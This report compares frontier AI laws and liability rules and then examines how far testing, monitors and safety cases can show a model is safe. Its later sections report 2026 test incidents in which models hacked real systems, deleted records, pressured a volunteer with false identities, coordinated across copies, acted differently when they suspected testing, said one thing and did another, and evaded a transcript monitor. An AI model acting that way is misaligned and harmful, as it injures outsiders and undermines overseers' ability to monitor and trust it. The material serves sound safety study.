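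Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those negotiations when she published her own six-point framework in October. Under the framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The framework contains no legislative text and does not specify penalties.

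Congress could pass Cantwell's plan without deciding which kind of duty developers owe, because that would depend on what NIST wrote. A required test or a maximum test score would create a duty of result, while a standard requiring "proportionate safeguards", a phrase in the framework, would mostly create a duty of conduct.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

### Proposals from developers and safety groups

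Two leading developers published plans for federal law in June 2026 that differ on what should happen after a bad test result. OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation before release, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the evaluator could not block the model. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The plan therefore imposes a duty of result to undergo an evaluation, whatever the evaluation finds. Khan also observes that the proposed annual audits would test a company only against its own framework.

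Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to "develop, publish, and follow" a safety framework and certify their compliance each year. Under one of its options for blocking models, a violation occurs if a risk assessment or independent evaluation finds that a model poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with its safeguards active. An agency could then fine the developer, ban it from deploying further models until it corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

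Of all these texts, this option comes closest to a duty of result about danger. Deploying a model with inadequate safeguards is a violation even if they were the best available and no one is ever harmed. But the duty concerns the risk that evaluators find, so a developer whose model passed every evaluation and then contributed to a catastrophe would not have violated it. Anthropic also suggests preventing the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, which would make the evaluators' conclusions decisive.

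In his June essay, Amodei compared this approach to aviation, where regulators test aircraft before they carry passengers. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety".

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, is more cautious. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would let the government block only models that could cause harm on the scale that California's statute calls catastrophic. Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision that overrides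 some state laws.

In November, Amodei outlined a further plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would be a pure duty of result, and it would be easy to check because a regulator would only need to establish whether the company had waited.

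Safety groups have concentrated on who writes the rules. In a letter dated 16 September 2026 and published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), 20 organisations urged the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They argued that companies cannot be trusted to write the rules for their own products. This is a direct objection to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, where the strictest duty is to follow a document the company wrote. The letter takes no position on whether the government's standards should require care or a result.

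TechSpot reports that a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The ban would impose a duty of result on development, so a company would violate it by building such a system, even if the system never hurt anyone.

### The texts compared

The table sorts the main duties by kind.

| Text and status | Operative words | Object | Standard | Trigger | Sanction |
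|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, art. 55 (in force) | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | The model's risk | Conduct | Supplying a model with systemic risk | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall |
| EU AI Act, art. 55 (in force) | "report, without undue delay" | Serious incidents | Result | An incident | Same |
| EU code, safety chapter (voluntary) | Ensure risks are "acceptable" | Risk under the company's criteria | Result for the decision to proceed, conduct for the criteria and assessment | Release or a major change | None of its own; the Commission enforces art. 55 |
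| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "reasonable care" | Producing an unreasonably risky model | Conduct | Developing a covered model | Civil penalties, mainly after harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 (in force) | "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" | The company's framework | Result | Becoming a large frontier developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Framework and incidents | Result | Becoming a large frontier developer; an incident | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
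| FRONTIER Act, s. 4 (bill) | "write, implement, comply with" | The company's framework | Result | Becoming a large frontier developer | Up to $1 million per day |
| FRONTIER Act, s. 8 (bill) | "suspending or restricting" | Development or use of a model | Result, once the order arrives | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million per day; prison |
| Senate talks (under negotiation) | "with the goal of preventing" | Product design | Conduct | Developing the most capable models | Undecided; the government could block a model |
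| Cantwell's framework (no bill text) | Meet NIST standards | Safeguards and test results | Depends on the standard | Developing a frontier model | Undecided |
| Anthropic's June framework (proposal) | No "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Risk found by evaluators | Result | An adverse evaluation of a deployed model | Fines; a ban on further deployment |
| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked in October) | Block models above a harm threshold | Release of a dangerous model | Result, once a judge orders it | An evaluator's report and a court case | A court order |
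| Anthropic's scaling policy (voluntary) | "aim to make sure" | Benefits exceeding costs | Conduct at most | The company's own decisions | None |

The sanctions also differ. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a European fine of €600 million for failing to mitigate systemic risk, which is a duty of conduct. California imposes a duty of result to follow a published framework, but ignoring it would cost the company at most $1 million per violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same failure could cost $365 million if it lasted a year. For a company that can afford to train a frontier model, the European duty is probably a stronger reason to be careful than California's, even though California's is stricter.

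## Negligence and strict liability when a careful developer causes harm

The fines in these laws go to governments, so people injured by a model need a separate claim for compensation, usually a tort claim in the United States. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Stricter rules would apply if software counted as a product, as it does under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, but American courts are divided on whether it does. So if a careful American developer's model contributes to a disaster, the developer may well owe the victims nothing. Many legal scholars would change this by making developers strictly liable.

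### A duty not to injure, or a price for taking risks

Some lawyers understand strict liability as a duty not to injure anyone, and others as a price on a lawful activity. Blasting with dynamite fits the second view well, because a quarry can usually go on blasting after an accident as long as it compensates the neighbours. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for frontier AI, uses blasting as an example (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*).

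The legal philosopher John Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, treated strict liability as a duty. He distinguished obligations to try from obligations to succeed, which correspond to duties of conduct and duties of result. Under strict liability, a drunk driver meets the obligation not to injure if nobody steps into the road, while someone who takes every imaginable precaution breaches it if harm follows anyway. Alan Brudner had objected that strict liability demands so much care for others that people would have to efface themselves. Gardner replied that it demands only success, not care. Extra care also stops helping at some point. A tightrope walker who practises all afternoon may be too tired to balance. Likewise, a developer with a duty of result has no reason to continue testing once further tests would not reduce the risk.

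Strict liability can be understood as a duty not to cause harm or as a price for causing it. Suppose a developer expects to earn $500 million in profit from releasing a model and pay $100 million in damages. If strict liability only sets a price, the release makes financial sense. If it imposes a duty, the developer is knowingly taking a serious chance of breaking the law, and a court might have grounds to stop it. A legislature that wants developers to avoid the harm, and not merely pay for it, should say so and add an injunction or a penalty.

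The jurist Tony Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, argued that people can be responsible for what they do without being to blame. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger, for example, still owes an apology and should help them up. In earlier work Honoré called this idea "outcome responsibility" and connected it with credit. A manager gets credit when the market happens to move in the firm's favour, and discredit when it moves the other way. Similarly, a developer takes the credit and the profit when its model discovers a useful drug in a way nobody fully understands. That is a reason for the developer to answer for the model's accidents too, even though it may seem unfair to say that a careful company has breached a duty by accident.

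But Honoré treated legal liability as narrower than responsibility. Helping a stranger up takes little effort, and his argument does not by itself show that a careful company should pay $10 billion. Most writers on AI liability therefore rely instead on arguments about how each rule would change what developers do.

### How courts decide what care is reasonable

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). When economists use this Hand formula, P is usually the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident.

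Fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand had ruled on two tugs that lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Only one line of tugs routinely supplied radios, but Hand held the owners liable. Radios were cheap, and he reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt useful equipment. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) retells the case to argue that voluntary AI standards may already have legal force, because American courts measure care by reasonable practice, not only common practice.

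Custom is hard to identify in an industry this small. Ramakrishnan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the few companies that dominate frontier AI. If three of these five use a safeguard and two do not, the industry hardly has a custom to follow. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, even one company's use of a safeguard is evidence that the others could have used it. The most cautious company could therefore raise the standard for the other four, so all five have a reason to hope that none of them adopts a new safeguard first.

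A safeguard that no company has tried is harder for a court to judge. Hand knew roughly what a radio cost and what the crews would have heard on it, but a court may not know what an AI safeguard like this would cost or how much it would reduce risk. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) expects that courts would not require developers to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. He thinks the field may agree on standards fairly easily, because few companies build these models and they use similar methods. But he notes that the US government, in its voluntary AI risk framework, acknowledges a lack of agreed ways to measure risk.

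If developers cannot agree, Choi suggests judging them by the standard for doctors and lawyers, who meet their duty by following an established custom of their profession, even one that most of their colleagues reject. That standard would suit a science with several schools of thought, but in a group of five companies, a minority school could be a single company, which would then be setting its own standard.

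The Hand formula avoids this problem but requires a probability, and the best estimates are probably in the developer's own files. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and recording risks. A developer that writes down a 2% chance of disaster can use the document to show that it was diligent, but a plaintiff can use it to show that the developer knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability might make this worse, because the developer would have even more to lose from evidence that its model caused harm and less to gain from a record of its care.

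### A $40 million precaution

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a $10 billion loss, and a $40 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce the expected loss from $200 million to $100 million. Because that reduction is greater than the precaution's cost, a developer that leaves it out is negligent under the Hand formula.

A developer that can pay $10 billion will take the precaution under either rule, but the rules differ in who bears the remaining $100 million of expected loss. Under strict liability, the developer bears that loss, so its total expected cost is $140 million. Under negligence, it owes nothing after taking the precaution, so the victims and their insurers bear the loss.

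Now suppose the developer has only $3 billion, so it cannot lose more than that however large the damage. The table shows its expected costs in millions of dollars, including the $40 million it spends if it takes the precaution, assuming courts always judge care correctly.

| Developer's position | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, no precaution | 200 | 200 |
| Can pay $10 billion, takes the precaution | 140 | 40 |
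| Has $3 billion, no precaution | 60 | 60 |
| Has $3 billion, takes the precaution | 70 | 40 |

Under strict liability, the $40 million precaution now reduces the developer's expected liability by only $30 million, the difference between 2% and 1% of $3 billion, so the developer does better to skip it. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the developer's entire $60 million of expected liability, so it is still worth the cost.

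The victims also do better under negligence in this case. Strict liability leaves the expected loss at $200 million, of which the developer can pay only $60 million, so the victims bear $140 million. Under negligence, the careful developer pays them nothing, but the expected loss they bear is only $100 million.

In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell analysed the "judgment proof" problem, which arises when firms cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Negligence does not solve it completely, but it can motivate precautions at firms too poor for strict liability to do so. In this example, the precaution is worthwhile for a developer with more than $2 billion under negligence, but only for one with more than $4 billion under strict liability. The largest AI developers are worth far more than that, but they would face the same problem if the possible loss were in the trillions.

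The advantage of negligence also depends on how accurate the courts are. If a third of careless developers escape liability because nobody can prove what they did wrong, carelessness costs the $3 billion developer only $40 million, which is no more than the precaution costs. Mistakes against careful developers weaken the incentive less, because courts would have to find two-thirds of them negligent before the precaution stopped being worthwhile. So negligence gives a developer with limited assets a better incentive only if victims can usually prove carelessness.

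Ramakrishnan uses a similar example to defend negligence. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can spend $10 million to reduce the chance to 1%, $50 million to reduce it to 0.5%, or $200 million to reduce it to 0.1%. He argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the two more expensive options. That may be true of the $50 million option, if courts would accept it as reasonable care. On these figures it cannot be true of the $200 million option, because even with no precautions the developer's expected liability is only 2% of its $5 billion in assets, or $100 million. No rule based on compensation alone would make it worth spending twice that amount. The Hand formula would still require the spending, because it would prevent far more in expected damage than it costs.

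Ramakrishnan accepts that liability cannot provide enough incentive when the harm would bankrupt the developer. He adds that a developer already facing a ruinous judgment might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. For these reasons he now thinks safety regulation before release is urgently needed, although in 2024 he said detailed regulation might be premature.

### How much of a risky activity to allow

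Shavell's best-known argument for strict liability is that it affects how much of an activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. In the example, a careful developer that can pay in full will release the model only if it expects to earn more than $140 million under strict liability, or more than $40 million under negligence. If the model would earn $90 million and benefit nobody else, releasing it would do more harm than good on average, but only strict liability would prevent the release.

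Courts may miss cases where a careful developer causes harm if they look only at how the developer acted. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares these cases to a road accident in which the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects that courts would similarly ask whether a developer used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. In a July 2026 manuscript, he adds that negligence does not help when no known precaution could have prevented the harmful behaviour.

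Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model that is too dangerous can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks courts don't question most decisions to drive because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but that society has not accepted the release of dangerous AI. This answers the claim that negligence never covers the decision to release, but the precedent is less helpful for a model that benefits most users and is dangerous only when used by a few. A jury might easily decide that releasing such a model was reasonable, even if it did slightly more harm than good.

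Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers pay for all the harm without receiving all the benefits. Suppose the $90 million model would also bring $80 million in benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients who get a correct diagnosis from a free chatbot. Releasing it would be worthwhile, since the total benefit of $170 million exceeds the $140 million cost, but strict liability would still prevent the release.

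Shavell's answer is to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits, as Weil (2024) also proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work. A general subsidy might persuade the company to release the model, but the company would still have a reason to make it refuse useful requests that occasionally lead to harm, such as questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would change that. He thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact one, and running it would take a great deal of expertise. This is a strong objection to strict liability for every use of a model, but a weaker one for the harms that frontier safety laws address, because few people benefit from the answers that lead to those harms, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

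Many supporters of strict liability would limit it to especially dangerous activities. American law already imposes it on activities such as blasting, which remain very risky even with reasonable care and are not in common use. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would apply that rule to AI, partly because developers admit they do not know what the technology can do. Ramakrishnan objects that dangerous abilities are hard to separate from ordinary ones. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software also helps people repair it. He also expects dangerous models to become common, which would take them outside the existing rule. A legislature could solve that legal problem by defining the covered harm, as California did for catastrophic risk, but it would still have to decide whether developers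 should pay when someone else misuses the model.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) would let the liability rule change over time. He supported strict liability in the near term because society did not yet depend on AI as it did on other software or medicine, so losing some AI services would do less harm. As AI became essential, courts could move to reasonable care or, where experts still disagreed, to the standard for doctors. Choi also pointed out that strict liability is supposed to make companies use what they know about reducing harm. If they do not know how to reduce it at an acceptable cost, strict liability only penalizes them. People who think AI is not ready for release may still want that penalty, since it would discourage developers from releasing their models.

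### Harm that nobody could pay for

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies for the risk of losses too large for any company to pay when a smaller accident reveals that risk. It combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation. Part of the punitive damages would go to an AI safety fund.

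Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing $100 million in damage, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a worse escape that causes $1 trillion in damage. The worse escape adds $100 million to the expected loss, but no court could collect $1 trillion from the developer. If the smaller escape happens, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages. Because the chance of that award is 1%, the developer would face an extra $100 million in expected cost before release, which equals the expected loss from the larger, uninsurable escape.

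American courts could not simply adopt this formula. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, so a careful developer would not owe them. The $10 billion award is also 100 times the compensation, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Even if a court allowed the award, a developer with $3 billion could not pay it in full.

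The smaller accident must also be connected to the larger danger. A court can learn little from a chatbot's bad medical advice about the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. He concedes that developers might prevent minor accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent a catastrophe, so he would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Even so, he accepts that liability cannot sufficiently deter disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents.

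Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive that limited assets weaken. Suppose the developer with $3 billion must insure the full $10 billion under strict liability. If the insurer charges the expected loss, taking the precaution cuts the premium from $200 million to $100 million, so spending $40 million on it is worthwhile again. Victims can also collect in full. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

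This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. If it charges every developer the same premium, a careful one saves nothing. Insurers have little accident data for setting prices, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they can cover all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model. If the law required more cover than anyone would sell, it would amount to a ban. The nuclear industry avoids this because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps its liability at the maximum insurance available, as Kierans and colleagues explain. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap.

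Another option is personal liability. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider it for officers and directors whose company wrongfully causes a catastrophe after failing to employ independent investigators. A company cannot lose more than its assets, but the people running it may take more care if their own money is also at risk.

### Bills that widen or limit liability

A Rhode Island bill from 2025, SB 358, would hold developers strictly liable in a narrow set of cases. Weil, who helped to design the bill, gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities and hides what it is doing. The developer would be liable to the victims, however careful it had been, if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could reasonably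 have foreseen that conduct.

SB 358 therefore covers a model that acts wrongfully on its own initiative. It would not help the victims of a user who directs a model to attack a power grid, because that user intended the harm. This exclusion avoids much of Ramakrishnan's concern about misuse, but it leaves out one of the main dangers that frontier safety laws are meant to address.

Other recent measures make narrower changes. According to Ramakrishnan, California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill in the US Senate, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability. California also lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for children. These chatbot measures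 concern harms to users far more than catastrophes.

Some legislators would instead protect developers from lawsuits if the developers meet certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, provided the developers publish specified documents about their models. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would help developers defend themselves against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models.

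Such a shield can be useful if its conditions include the right precautions. In the earlier example, if the developer must spend the $40 million to qualify, it has at least as strong an incentive to do so as under a perfectly accurate negligence rule, and it need not worry about mistaken verdicts. If the conditions omit the precaution, the developer can save the $40 million and owe nothing, while the victims bear the full $200 million of expected loss and could not rely on *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the accepted standard was too low. The danger is greatest if the developer writes the framework itself, as under California's SB 53, because it could then choose the precautions that protect it from lawsuits.

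## What can be shown about a model's safety before harm occurs

Lawsuits, insurance payouts and punitive damages come after an accident, but a regulator enforcing a duty of result before release needs evidence about a harm that has not happened yet. Developers can offer test results, structured safety arguments or mathematical proofs. These can support narrow claims about a model, but none can yet establish that it will never contribute to a catastrophe.

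### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer puts a model through n trials and sees no failure. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, and assume that it stays the same and that the trials are independent. The probability of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

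Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials.

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can therefore claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below one in ten million, it needs about 30 million trials with no failures, or about 47 million with one. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, because a model that handles a billion requests a week would fail about 100 times a week. To be 95% confident that the model has at least a 95% chance of a week without failures, the developer would need about 58 billion trials with no failures.

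In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking how much a clean record should change an observer's beliefs. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of a thousand more. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. An observer with good reasons to trust the program needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the testing.

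In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

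The number of trials is less of an obstacle for AI developers than it was for NASA, because developers can run many copies of a model at once. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access. A large developer could test a model on thirty million short questions. Long tasks are harder, since thirty million runs of ten hours each would take 100,000 copies about four months, and every run would have to be checked for failures. If an automated checker catches only half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many trials with no detected failures to support the same claim.

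Repairs also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program much less reliable, so only another long run without failures can restore confidence. Retraining a model after a failure changes connections throughout the network, so earlier results may no longer apply. The faults that remain are also the hardest to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one military program in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

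### Why tests differ from real use

The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble the conditions the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. An aircraft's computer operates under much the same physics on every flight, but people keep finding new things to do with a general-purpose model, and some of them are trying to make it fail.

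An attacker can keep trying requests until one works, then reuse or share it. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, described an automated method of producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat even the best-defended systems across many different requests. A safeguard that has stopped 30 million ordinary attempts might fail every time against someone who has such an input.

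A model's abilities can also change after testing without retraining. A customer may connect it to new tools or let it work on a problem for longer. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on a model's computing power during a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that fails a task under a low limit may therefore still be able to do it with more computing power.

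### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, which the developers' earlier tests had not predicted. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, involving four of its Claude models and seven test runs. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

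In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it identified a target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders, although it had tried to abandon the task.

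AISI had a similar case in July, but it had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI and Anthropic had both switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the incidents do not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

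These failures were fairly common in the conditions that produced them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. At that rate, 20 independent runs of the same exercise would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem. But more trials of the kind Anthropic was already running might not have helped, because by its own account it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

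AISI's runs were also not fully independent, although the rule of three assumes that one trial does not affect another. AISI reports that one copy of the model left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and that later copies found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. A developer that tests copies of a model in isolation can learn little about what they might do together.

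Anthropic's pre-release evaluations also failed to show how much one training decision mattered. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on impossible tasks where the only way to earn a reward was to stop. Employees found the other version more useful. It scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released this second version and now considers that choice a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

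### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July case in a simulation with several models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack, but its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. The researchers think this may partly explain why it did not attack, in which case the test would make the model look safer than it is.

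Anthropic, by contrast, found that its models seemed more willing to do harm when they concluded that their surroundings were fake. In 150 runs of a simulated hacking exercise, it recorded a severely harmful action in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the setting as fake. Mythos 5's reasoning treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs, and only the people or accounts as fake in the other 24%. These rates could overstate the danger, because the setting was in fact a simulation and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

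A regulator therefore cannot correct a test score by a fixed amount. Models also mistake real systems for tests. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents and asked several models whether the systems were real, Mythos 5.1 identified them as real about 65% and 79% of the time, respectively, compared with at most about 22% for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence too. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. AISI's replays support this. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to show Mythos 5 that the volunteer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, the model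 increasingly said that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues found some gap between what models said they would do and what they did in six of the seven models they compared, but its size depended on how they worded the question. Asking a model whether it would do something harmful is a poor substitute for watching it work for 20 hours, although it takes much less time.

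Newer models did better in most of Anthropic's replications. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave its restricted environment in a set of coding tasks. But even no failures in 150 runs, the number Anthropic used for the hacking exercise, would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 2%. Newer models also don't always do better. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

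### Safety cases

Because no single test is enough, engineers in other industries combine evidence in a safety case. AISI defines an AI safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so a reviewer can challenge each claim separately. For example, to argue that a model cannot help a novice shut down a power grid, a developer would have to show that its tests cover the necessary skills, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that this performance was too weak to give a novice meaningful help.

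In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues grouped the main arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe into three kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause one, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. For much more powerful future systems, they added a fourth kind, which relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

Inability is the easiest of these to test, and in 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills for cyberattacks. But that argument stops holding as models gain those skills. In 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The developer of such a model has to rely more on controls or on the model's trustworthiness.

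In 2025, AISI published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Arguments of this kind are difficult to make because safeguards can fail together. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets past both when their failures are independent, but one in 100 does when the same attacks defeat both. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version.

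Anthropic tested its monitors by running them over the transcripts of three incidents. The percentages in the table are shares of the model's actions.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block hacking | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Action checker in Anthropic's coding tool | Denied 66% | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
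| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% | Flagged the incident, mainly because the model wrote about the harm | Flagged about 50% during the attack |

The monitor that reviews transcripts, described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage. It missed the worst incident because it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. The same faulty reasoning caused both the model's attack and the monitor's failure to flag it, so a safety case that treated the two failures as independent would have been badly wrong. The filters did much better, but a safety case can count them only where they are switched on.

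A developer cannot keep controls in place after releasing a model whose files anyone can download. In October 2026 AISI assessed one possible substitute, removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models. It found that the method was effective, but that the effect might not last if someone trained the model further.

An argument from trustworthiness depends on how well the developer understands the model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning. The 2026 incidents, which Anthropic had not predicted, give reviewers more reason for caution.

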